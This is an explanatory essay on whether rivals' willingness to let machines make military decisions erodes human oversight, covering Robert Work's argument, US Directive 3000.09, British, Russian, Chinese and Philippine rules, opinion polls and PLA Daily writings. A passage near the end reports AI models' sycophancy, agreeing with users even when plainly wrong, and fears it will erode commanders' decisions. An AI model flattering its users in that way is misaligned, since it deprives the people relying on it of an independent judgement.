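# How rivals' willingness to delegate to machines affects human oversight of military AI

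## Delegating military decisions to machines, and the claim about rivals

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, guide weapons, plan operations and defend computer networks, and each state decides for itself how much of that work a human has to approve. Officials who want to loosen human control, or who fear they will have to, often argue that if a rival lets its machines decide more, it will act faster and everyone else will have to follow. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, raised this worry at a Washington Post forum on 30 March 2016. He said the United States might meet a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. The remark appears in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official.

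Work had already explained why he expected this in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech on 14 December to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He hypothesized that authoritarian governments "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see their own people as the weak link and do not trust them. His evidence was fairly thin. He cited China's spending on robotics, a Russian general's forecast that a fully robotic unit might soon fight on its own, and the Soviet plan to network sensors with precision weapons, which he said Moscow had meant to automate completely. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reported that he gave a further motive at the 2016 forum, saying that weapons that act alone keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders.

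In 2015, though, Work thought this kind of automation would be the rivals' weakness. He expected people who had grown up in a democracy, working with machines, to beat it easily. A month before the CNAS speech, according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, he hoped that competing with the United States would force an authoritarian power to change its military and eventually its society. By May 2016 he sounded less sure. A slide deck by Scharre (2018), *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes him asking how the United States should respond if rivals "go to Terminators" and these prove "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". That August, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said more bluntly of other countries, "They are not going to be as constrained as we are", and foresaw a fundamental disadvantage for the United States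 if it held back. In 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued instead for keeping humans in the decision to kill.

### What a military can hand over

In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), Work defined autonomy as delegation, or giving some entity "the ability to create their own courses of action, and choose among them". It is therefore useful to ask which choices the users of any system have delegated to it.

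A strike involves finding possible targets, choosing one, approving the attack and carrying it out. Machines first took over part of the last step. In 1943 Germany introduced a torpedo that steered toward the sound of a ship, but a human still picked the ship. Giving a machine the choice of target is a bigger step, which Paul Scharre's *Army of None* illustrates by comparing two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew must know of a particular radar before firing. Israel's Harpy, a drone that explodes on its target, can search for two and a half hours over some 500 kilometres. Its crew chooses an area and a type of target, and the Harpy picks the radar. The Harpy has more freedom in time and space than the HARM without being especially clever, and for Scharre that freedom makes a weapon autonomous.

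Delegation can also occur with software that controls no weapon. A decision-support system sorts information, proposes targets or drafts options, such as a campaign plan, for a human who decides. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) questioned whether commanders would really be free to reject a machine's advice in a war fought at machine speed. If they are not, authority shifts to the machine without anyone ordering the change.

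In cyber operations, the handover can be more explicit. *Cyber C2* (2024) describes a scheme in which humans write their goals and the limits of the software's authority in a form the software can read. The software then plans, executes and monitors a multi-step operation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives some reasons a military might want this: speed, having more software agents than people can manage individually, and operating on networks with no outside connection, where an agent cannot report back for instructions.

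Writers on the subject sort these arrangements by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of searching, deciding and attacking.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The Harop, a later version of the Harpy, has a radio link through which an operator can direct it to a target. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, works this way in its automatic mode. The crew sets which threats it may engage, and it then fires at incoming missiles unless someone intervenes. According to *Army of None*, at least thirty countries have similar defences. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, as with the original Harpy once it is in the air. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This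 definition includes Aegis in automatic mode and the Harpy, but not a Harop waiting for its operator to direct it.

Officials use these labels more loosely. Work told Scharre that there would always be a man or woman in the loop, but he counted the person who launches a weapon into a wide area and leaves it to pick its own targets there. By that standard, the Harpy also has a human in the loop. Two governments could both promise to keep a human in the loop and mean quite different things.

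### Checks before use

Oversight here means all the human checks on a military AI system. These are testing, legal review and authorisation to field the system, followed by control at the moment of firing. Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must review new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

The German torpedoes show why the earlier checks matter. According to Scharre, two U-boats sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own torpedoes circled back toward the noise of their propellers. Germany then added a rule keeping the homing device off for the first 400 metres, and crews learned to dive and go silent after firing. Approval at launch would not have prevented the sinkings, because the crews had meant to fire.

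In the CNAS discussion, Work said that engineers should first verify an AI algorithm, operators should then experiment with it in messy conditions, and the people who will use it should then train with it until they trust it. To show the practical value of trust, he said that Israeli troops in the 1973 Yom Kippur War made less use of the American anti-tank missiles rushed to them because they had never trained with the weapons.

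A state can reduce human control or testing without reducing the other. It could require an officer to approve each shot but halve the testing, or test a weapon for ten years and then let it fire unsupervised. Arguments about rivals are used against both checks. When Work praised slow, conservative Pentagon testing in 2017, Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* replied that enemies would learn to predict machines that testing had made predictable, and that machines waiting for human permission would lose to ones that fired first. The effects of cutting both checks can also compound. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that a military which hands decisions to cyber agents for speed or numbers, rather than because the agents are reliable, should expect more mistakes. It adds that attackers may tolerate those mistakes more readily than defenders.

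### The delegation threshold

States can be compared by their delegation threshold, the point beyond which a state will not let a machine decide without a human. The threshold takes three forms. A government may declare it in a policy document or an official's speech. It may also build the threshold into its institutions through the reviews a weapon must pass, the operating modes it buys and the permissions an officer needs. Its forces also show a threshold in practice by what they let machines do.

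Pellerin (2016) reported for the Defense Department's news service that Work said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. In 2017, Breaking Defense recorded an example he gave. A missile might carry a list of five permitted targets in order of priority, and if it could not find the fifth, it would have to dive into the sea or destroy itself. But even one official's declared threshold can be hard to determine. Work had also told Scharre that he saw no problem with letting a loitering weapon decide what to hit in an area clear of friendly forces.

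A military can be willing to buy a weapon that attacks without human approval but reluctant to use it. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon, search for Soviet ships and attack one without human approval. The navy never fired it in combat. The missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, remembered it as "a weapon we just didn't want to fire" and told Scharre that permission to fire it was unlikely in anything short of all-out war.

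Militaries can also be less restrained in practice than their declared policies. Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research reminded Scharre that American naval officers said throughout the 1920s and 1930s that they would never wage unrestricted submarine warfare. The order to wage it went out four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. This is only an analogy, since the case did not involve delegating decisions to machines, but it is a reason not to treat a peacetime policy as a forecast of wartime conduct.

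### The claim in five premises

Work's worry, and the many later versions of it, run through five premises:

1. States' delegation thresholds differ.
2. Looser human control brings a military advantage.
3. Other states notice the gap, or believe there is one.
4. That belief, and not some other cause, leads them to loosen their own control.
5. Nothing that holds them back is strong enough to stop them.

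Work told Scharre that "the only way that we would go down that path" was if adversaries went first and the United States then found itself at a disadvantage, working at human speed against machine speed. Both conditions had to hold, so a rival that delegated more but fought worse as a result would give nobody a reason to follow.

The first two premises need to be true if the claim is used as advice ("we should loosen control because they have"). Even if they are false, the claim can still predict how governments will behave, because officials act on what they believe. Perceived risk asymmetry is the belief, true or false, that a rival accepts dangers one's own side would refuse. Kendall's remark about less constrained competitors is an example, and such a remark can influence budgets or rules whether or not anyone has checked it. It is easy to confuse the prediction with the advice, but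 evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Militaries have reasons to delegate that have little to do with a rival's attitude to machines. Aegis has an automatic mode because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond, and a missile coming in at Mach 6 leaves the same few seconds whether a person or a computer launched it. A drone whose radio link has been jammed must either act on its own or abandon its mission. Work's exception for cyber and electronic warfare also rested on speed. None of these examples shows a state copying a rival's looser control. The causes can overlap, since a rival's delegation helps shorten the defender's time to respond if automation lets the rival launch bigger and faster attacks. But that link has to be shown in each case, and a general trend toward automation is not enough evidence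 for it.

As for the fifth premise, the restraints include practical concerns as well as conscience and law. Selva appealed to conscience, and Work stressed that the commander who uses an AI system answers for its mistakes. McGrath did not want to fire a scarce missile at a patch of sea that might be empty, and he most wanted a future weapon to have a data link so that he could keep communicating with it.

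These premises might produce what international relations theory calls a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Suppose a navy, worried about missile salvos, lets its ships' defences fire without approval and later gives similar software to the drones that escort them. A neighbour sees armed drones that need not wait for orders, cannot be sure they are there only for defence, and loosens control over its own. The first navy takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Unlike Work's 2015 hypothesis, this does not require either side to be reckless or authoritarian. Two states with the same threshold for delegating could still lead each other to lower it. Software makes the problem worse because outsiders can see so little of it. Britain's Brimstone missile, for instance, has a mode in which a salvo divides up the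 targets inside a set area by itself, and its maker advertises that a software change is enough to enable this mode. In the 2020 CNAS discussion, Work made the same point about China. He said American satellites could count Soviet bombers and missile silos but cannot observe an algorithm, so analysts have to look for hints in intelligence reports and for weapons that behave oddly in exercises.

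## What national rules let machines decide

Nobody outside an armed force can inspect its software, but many governments publish the rules they expect their forces to follow. These rules provide a first test of the premise that states differ in how much they are willing to delegate to machines. They show what a state declares and some of what it has built into its institutions, but very little about what its forces do in the field.

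### The American directive

The current published version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator picks the target. A weapon that can pick its own target counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it, as with Aegis. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only what an operator has selected, either a single target or a "specific target group". The group must be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than a model of tank, so the Harpy's crew have not selected a target by this standard.

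Homing missiles that find their target after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew chose. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend it to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in that category.

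The design of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Because the phrase refers to the use of force in general rather than to each shot, a commander could arguably meet the standard by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and what it may attack, without seeing the target.

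Even American officers have misread this policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that it required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong". According to Lawfare, some leaders in the Defense Department also wrongly saw the review process as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Part of the American military may therefore have followed a stricter rule than the written policy for some years.

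The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon. The department accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking.

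Autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. The first, before formal development, requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second, before fielding, requires the same approvals, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

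Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or very large attacks, if they fire only at objects and not at people;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again firing only at objects;
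- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

Aegis falls under the second exemption. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised defences only for sites and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 revision added the third exemption, so a supervised gun guarding an uncrewed boat no longer needs approval from three senior officials. This was a substantive change, although Lawfare described the revision as mainly a matter of clarity.

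The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 rules, the waiver could not cover the legal review that was part of the senior review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

### What the directive does not forbid

The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Michael Horowitz, whose office handled its revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). Three officials can refuse a weapon, but they can also approve one that targets people without human supervision if they are satisfied with its design, testing and legality.

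The directive does not cover mines, unarmed drones or cyber capabilities. Horowitz said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the Defense Department saw no need to add a requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Omitting cyber capabilities is at least consistent with Work's exception for cyber warfare. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out most decision-support software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic noted in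 *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

It is hard to know how much the review process constrains the Pentagon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the department had waived it for those that did. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A congressional watchdog has since examined a broader set of AI projects, including some for target recognition, and found that they did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

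The directive may also be about to change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary that a rapid update might put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the secretary would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) published the letter's contents. According to Tan, the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text remains the one to use.

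### Britain, Russia and the Philippines

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers defence AI in general and, unlike American policy, does not sort weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's 2022 policy paper, calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The paper accepts that this can mean setting a system's limits in advance, with nobody supervising it live, although its wording sounds stricter than the American phrase.

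The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings" because they all rest on the same law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The formulas differ in the procedures, training and records they imply. Australia has not yet published its own operational standard, and The Cove says Australian officers in coalition operations work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. A state can thus adopt a threshold for delegation by using a partner's software, without having decided on one itself.

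Russia declares fewer limits. In its papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has applied the term only to fully autonomous unmanned equipment, other than ordnance, that carries out its missions without any operator involvement. It holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In November 2025, Russia and the United States voted against a UN committee resolution urging progress toward an agreement on these weapons, while 156 states voted in favour and China abstained, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, the US military academy. A vote on a resolution is weak evidence of how a state fights.

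The Philippines wants some autonomous weapons prohibited, even though it has a territorial dispute with China and so has something to lose from restraint. In 2023 it joined Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria and others in proposing a new protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons. The draft would ban only those autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, including unpredictable and indiscriminate ones, and put the rest under strict human oversight.

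### China's five conditions

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, restates the five features of an unacceptable weapon:

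1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it is active.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its functions beyond what humans predicted.

Some of these features would alarm people on their own, but the definition requires all five together, which narrows the prohibition. The original Harpy is lethal, and arguably it also works without an operator and cannot be called off. It is not prohibited, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. An old-fashioned landmine kills, works without an operator, cannot be called off and explodes under anyone who steps on it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it does not learn. Even a weapon with all five features would fall outside the category if its maker added an off switch.

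Militaries also seem to have little reason to want such a weapon. An army could not stop it or predict how it would change, and it would attack the army's own soldiers along with anything else it met. China could therefore sign a ban on this class without giving up any weapon it was likely to build.

Mako similarly criticizes the threshold for leaving out many systems that China is developing, including some that might fail to tell civilians from combatants. He writes that in practice it fits a human on the loop better than one who approves every target. He also notes that a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review the legality of new weapons, but that China discloses little about the process. He acknowledges that other major powers are also secretive; the Pentagon, for example, is silent about its own reviews.

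A more favourable reading emphasises the second category. According to the CISS glossary, acceptable weapons should always remain under human control, allow human intervention at any time and comply with the law of war. Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than anything in the American directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can recall. The CISS group takes meaningful human control to mean that people confirm critical steps such as verifying the target and executing the strike, though it presents this as its own understanding and not as an official military term. The working paper's case against a broader ban is that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence.

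The glossary also says that unacceptable weapons should have, "but not be limited to", the five features. This could mean that a weapon might be unacceptable on other grounds, which would widen the ban. It could equally mean that a weapon must have further features before the ban applies, which would narrow it further. The critics' reading fits the list better, and Mako says that China kept to the five-part test through the 2025 talks. But the favourable reading still has some basis, because a state that honoured the second category would have to keep a working link to every autonomous weapon it used. A weapon like the Harpy, which nobody can stop but which does not learn or kill at random, falls into neither category.

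### A drone that loses its radio link

The differences between these texts are easier to see in a single case. Suppose an operator is flying an armed drone toward enemy lines when jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's software recognises a military vehicle, and the drone dives and destroys it. Whether the texts allow this strike depends a good deal on whether the operator had marked that vehicle before the link failed, or the drone found it afterwards using a stored list of vehicle types.

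| Rules | Operator marked this vehicle first | Drone found the vehicle by itself |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2023) | Semi-autonomous: testing and legal review, but no senior review | Autonomous: senior approval before development and before fielding, unless waived |
| Britain | Allowed if the human involvement suits the context | Possibly allowed, if the limits set beforehand were tight enough |
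| China (2022 paper) | Not "unacceptable", but fails the demand for intervention at any time | Same result, with a weaker claim to human control |
| Russia | Allowed, subject to the existing law of war | Allowed, subject to the existing law of war |
| Philippines and co-sponsors (2023 proposal) | Probably allowed under strict oversight | Banned if the drone cannot reliably tell lawful targets from others; otherwise strict oversight |

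American policy used to be more explicit about what a weapon may do after losing contact with its operator. Under the 2012 directive, designers of a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to ensure that, if communications failed, it would not select and attack any target an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits that requirement. Its definitions still cover some of these cases, because a drone that its makers intend to find new targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. But the earlier rule required a safeguard in the design, whereas the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intentions. The 2012 rule would therefore have applied more clearly to a drone that can pick new targets but whose manual tells crews not to use it that way.

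Under China's text, the drone is far from "unacceptable", because a human launched it, it attacks only certain vehicles and it does not learn. But it does not qualify as "acceptable" either, because nobody can intervene once the link is jammed. On the CISS group's reading, the strike might still satisfy meaningful human control if an operator had confirmed both the target and the strike before the jamming began, but not if the drone found the vehicle later. Russia's definition hardly applies, because an operator took part in the mission. If the drone destroys itself on impact, Russia could also call it ordnance.

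None of the four military powers' texts flatly forbids either version of the attack. The United States requires more paperwork, including the signatures of named officials, which is a real institutional difference if the officials use it. But the American and Russian declared thresholds are closer than American talk of less constrained rivals suggests, and China's second category is on its face the most demanding of the four. The widest gap on paper is between these powers and states like the Philippines. The texts therefore give only modest support to the first premise for rival powers, which is the case the argument depends on. They cannot rule out a large difference in practice, but for China the evidence of one would have to come from its military writings, its weapons and how its forces use them.

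### Whether public opinion can fill the gap

When official texts are this vague, public surveys may seem to show what a state will accept. The polling firm Ipsos has run several on autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked respondents how they felt about their use in war. In late 2018 it surveyed nearly 19,000 adults online in 26 countries and found 61 percent opposed, 22 percent in favour and the rest unsure. Two years later, in 28 countries, 62 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour.

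The national results are evidence against the idea that Americans are unusually squeamish. In the 2018 poll, opposition stood at 60 percent in China, 59 percent in Russia, 54 percent in Britain and 52 percent in the United States. These gaps are too small to support firm conclusions, and online panels in a country like China overrepresent urban and educated people. Still, if public attitudes set a state's threshold, we would expect Russia to be somewhat more restrained than the United States and both governments to favour a ban, but neither is the case. The poll also didn't measure what the same people would accept during a war.

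In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who had led the Pentagon office, and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in individuals, meaning their tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

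People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's self-confidence also affected the results.

The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, and officers with months of training on a particular system may behave differently. A national average from such a test measures a state's threshold for delegating to machines no better than a poll does, because states decide through ministries, reviewers and commanders. The experiment is more useful as a warning that two armies could both require a human to approve every target, yet the one whose operators had only a little training in AI might in practice leave more of the decision to the machine.

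## Whether China delegates more than the United States, and what each believes of the other

American officials who warn of a rival with fewer scruples about delegating to machines usually mean China. China's declared rules give their warning little support. But outsiders cannot see how China's armed forces, the PLA, set the controls on their weapons, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence. Researchers have looked at how the Chinese Communist Party treats PLA officers, what the PLA's newspaper and journals publish, and what the PLA tries to buy.

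### What distrust of officers might lead to

The Party doubts both the competence and the loyalty of its officers. For years the PLA's own press has used the slogan "five incapables" to say that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Because China has not fought a major war since 1979, few commanders have had a chance to learn these skills in combat.

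The doubts about loyalty are clearest at the top of the PLA. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, the commission's chief of joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven seats are now filled, one by Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the other by a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), an article by a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, gives these details and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

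Robert Work reasoned in 2015 that leaders like these would automate because they see people as the weak link. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the argument more cautiously. It states as fact that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, but says only that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to weak and inexperienced officers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) similarly described China as using AI war games and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience.

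The same distrust could lead to the opposite result, because a party that will not let officers improvise might be just as unwilling to let software do it. Western armies often use mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* that PLA writers expect coming wars to put growing demands on human decision-makers. Some of those writers want mission command for that reason, but RAND says it conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

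The better inference depends partly on what the Party distrusts. If it mainly thinks its officers are bad at planning, software that plans better is attractive. If it mainly fears disloyalty, the answer is less clear. A program cannot join a faction, but people have to build and maintain it, an enemy might corrupt it, and the Party cannot punish it for losing a battle.

The Party could also use a great deal of AI without letting machines decide much. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, reports that Chinese theorists expect working with machines to improve the PLA's centralised decision-making enormously. Better sensors and faster analysis could let a general in Beijing see what a battalion is doing and give it orders directly. The battalion commander would lose discretion, but mostly to the general rather than to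 a machine. Washington might see this as a rush toward automated war even if the PLA's delegation threshold had hardly changed.

### Commanders and machines in the PLA's newspaper

Lim's study of the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, is the largest body of evidence on what the PLA tells its own officers. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine.

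The number of articles asserting the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles that mentioned AI, "intelligentization" (the PLA's word for bringing AI into warfare) or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of these AI articles that asserted the commander's authority therefore rose from about one in 21 to one in 16. That is a modest change, and much of the increase probably comes from the newspaper writing more about AI's role in command, since articles linking the two roughly tripled. But the message clearly did not become less common as enthusiasm for AI grew.

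In the articles Lim describes, AI sorts information and drafts options. Their main argument is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. They would let commanders grant machines limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene, which is closer to a human on the loop than to one who approves every shot. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing weak commanders with AI. Arguments about battle and command outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one, which is surprising if the Party's fear of losing control is what keeps humans in charge. However, he warns against reading too much into that ratio, because defending commanders in professional language can also serve a political purpose.

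An official newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so its articles cannot reveal what officers privately think. Lim therefore treats them as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity, because they show a position that the PLA has repeatedly approved and has not revised. He counted keywords and did not have people classify each article, so his numbers show how often the newspaper uses certain ways of framing the issue but cannot replace a close reading.

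The newspaper deserves somewhat more weight than a diplomat's speech because its main audience is the PLA itself. An officer who reads every week that he must make the final decision has some reason to think his superiors will hold him to it. But the leadership would also have good reason to publish such articles if it were about to hand much of its officers' work to machines and wanted to reassure them.

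A closer reading of a smaller sample shows more disagreement. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons.

Some writers expected AI to take over decisions in stages. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, firing or a whole operation. In the last stage, AI would be involved in everything from planning to combat and would dominate battlefield decisions. One reason they gave was that AI had outscored more than 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, so it might well surpass most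 commanders too. That argument is weak because candidates in a bar exam don't face an enemy trying to deceive them.

Other articles in Takagi's sample raised that objection, noting that intercepted messages and reconnaissance data are unlabeled, that an enemy mixes false data with true, and that a language model asked about military matters outside its training can only answer at random. Some called for a human in the loop for legal and ethical reasons, and predicted that humans would remain the "supreme rulers of the battlefield" for the foreseeable future. Takagi concluded that the PLA understands the dangers well and that its worries resemble those in American articles. In a later interview, *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026), he drew on PLA Daily theory essays from 2023 and 2024 and said that practical uses such as situational awareness, decision support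 and unmanned weapons dominate the discussion.

Takagi's findings seem to conflict with Lim's, since both read the same newspaper and Takagi found writers who expected AI to dominate battlefield decisions. Part of the explanation is probably that Lim counted statements about who holds authority, while the writers Takagi describes were forecasting what AI will be able to do. Someone can expect machines to eventually plan better than most officers and still insist that an officer approve the orders. But if the forecast came true, that approval might be little more than a formality. Takagi counts articles by topic, not by their position on this question, so his study cannot show how many writers expect AI to dominate.

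More recent warnings in the PLA Daily suggest that the PLA has begun to worry about this problem. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) covered an article from New Year's Eve 2024, which argued that AI lacks self-awareness and should enhance human agency rather than replace it. The South China Morning Post has since reported another PLA Daily article about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when they are plainly wrong. Its writer feared that this would erode commanders' decisions. A sycophantic model leaves the human formally in charge but removes much of the benefit of having two separate judgements.

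### Less human control closer to the fighting

Statements about "the commander" often concern campaigns and strategy, and the PLA might accept much looser control over a drone or a missile. Iida (2020), in a Japanese-language paper on the PLA's view of AI's military impact, reported that PLA writers expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, while humans withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns with AI's help. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, also found Chinese writers more willing to reduce human control at the tactical level.

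This is probably the best support in Chinese military writing for the American worry. Most of the weapons discussed in debates about rivals and autonomy are tactical. If PLA writers reserve human judgement for the campaign level, then the many newspaper articles about the commander's final authority are compatible with drones that choose their own targets.

But the United States also gives machines the most freedom at the tactical level. For instance, nobody proposes letting Aegis decide whether to start a war. Showing that China delegates more would require comparing similar weapons in similar situations, such as an American and a Chinese drone that have both lost radio contact over a battlefield. Neither the Japanese nor the American study makes that comparison, and both describe forecasts and theory, often about equipment that did not exist yet.

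Chinese specialists who write about practical problems are less confident about machines. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers worried that AI that was not trustworthy enough could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or perform badly in combat.

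These misgivings are useful evidence that the Chinese military is not indifferent to risk. They cannot show how common such caution is, because Bresnick selected the 59 articles for discussing difficulties. He adds that the writers may not know about the latest secret systems and that censors may have removed some articles, and he makes no claim about the writers' influence. All of the articles date from before language models entered the military debate in 2023.

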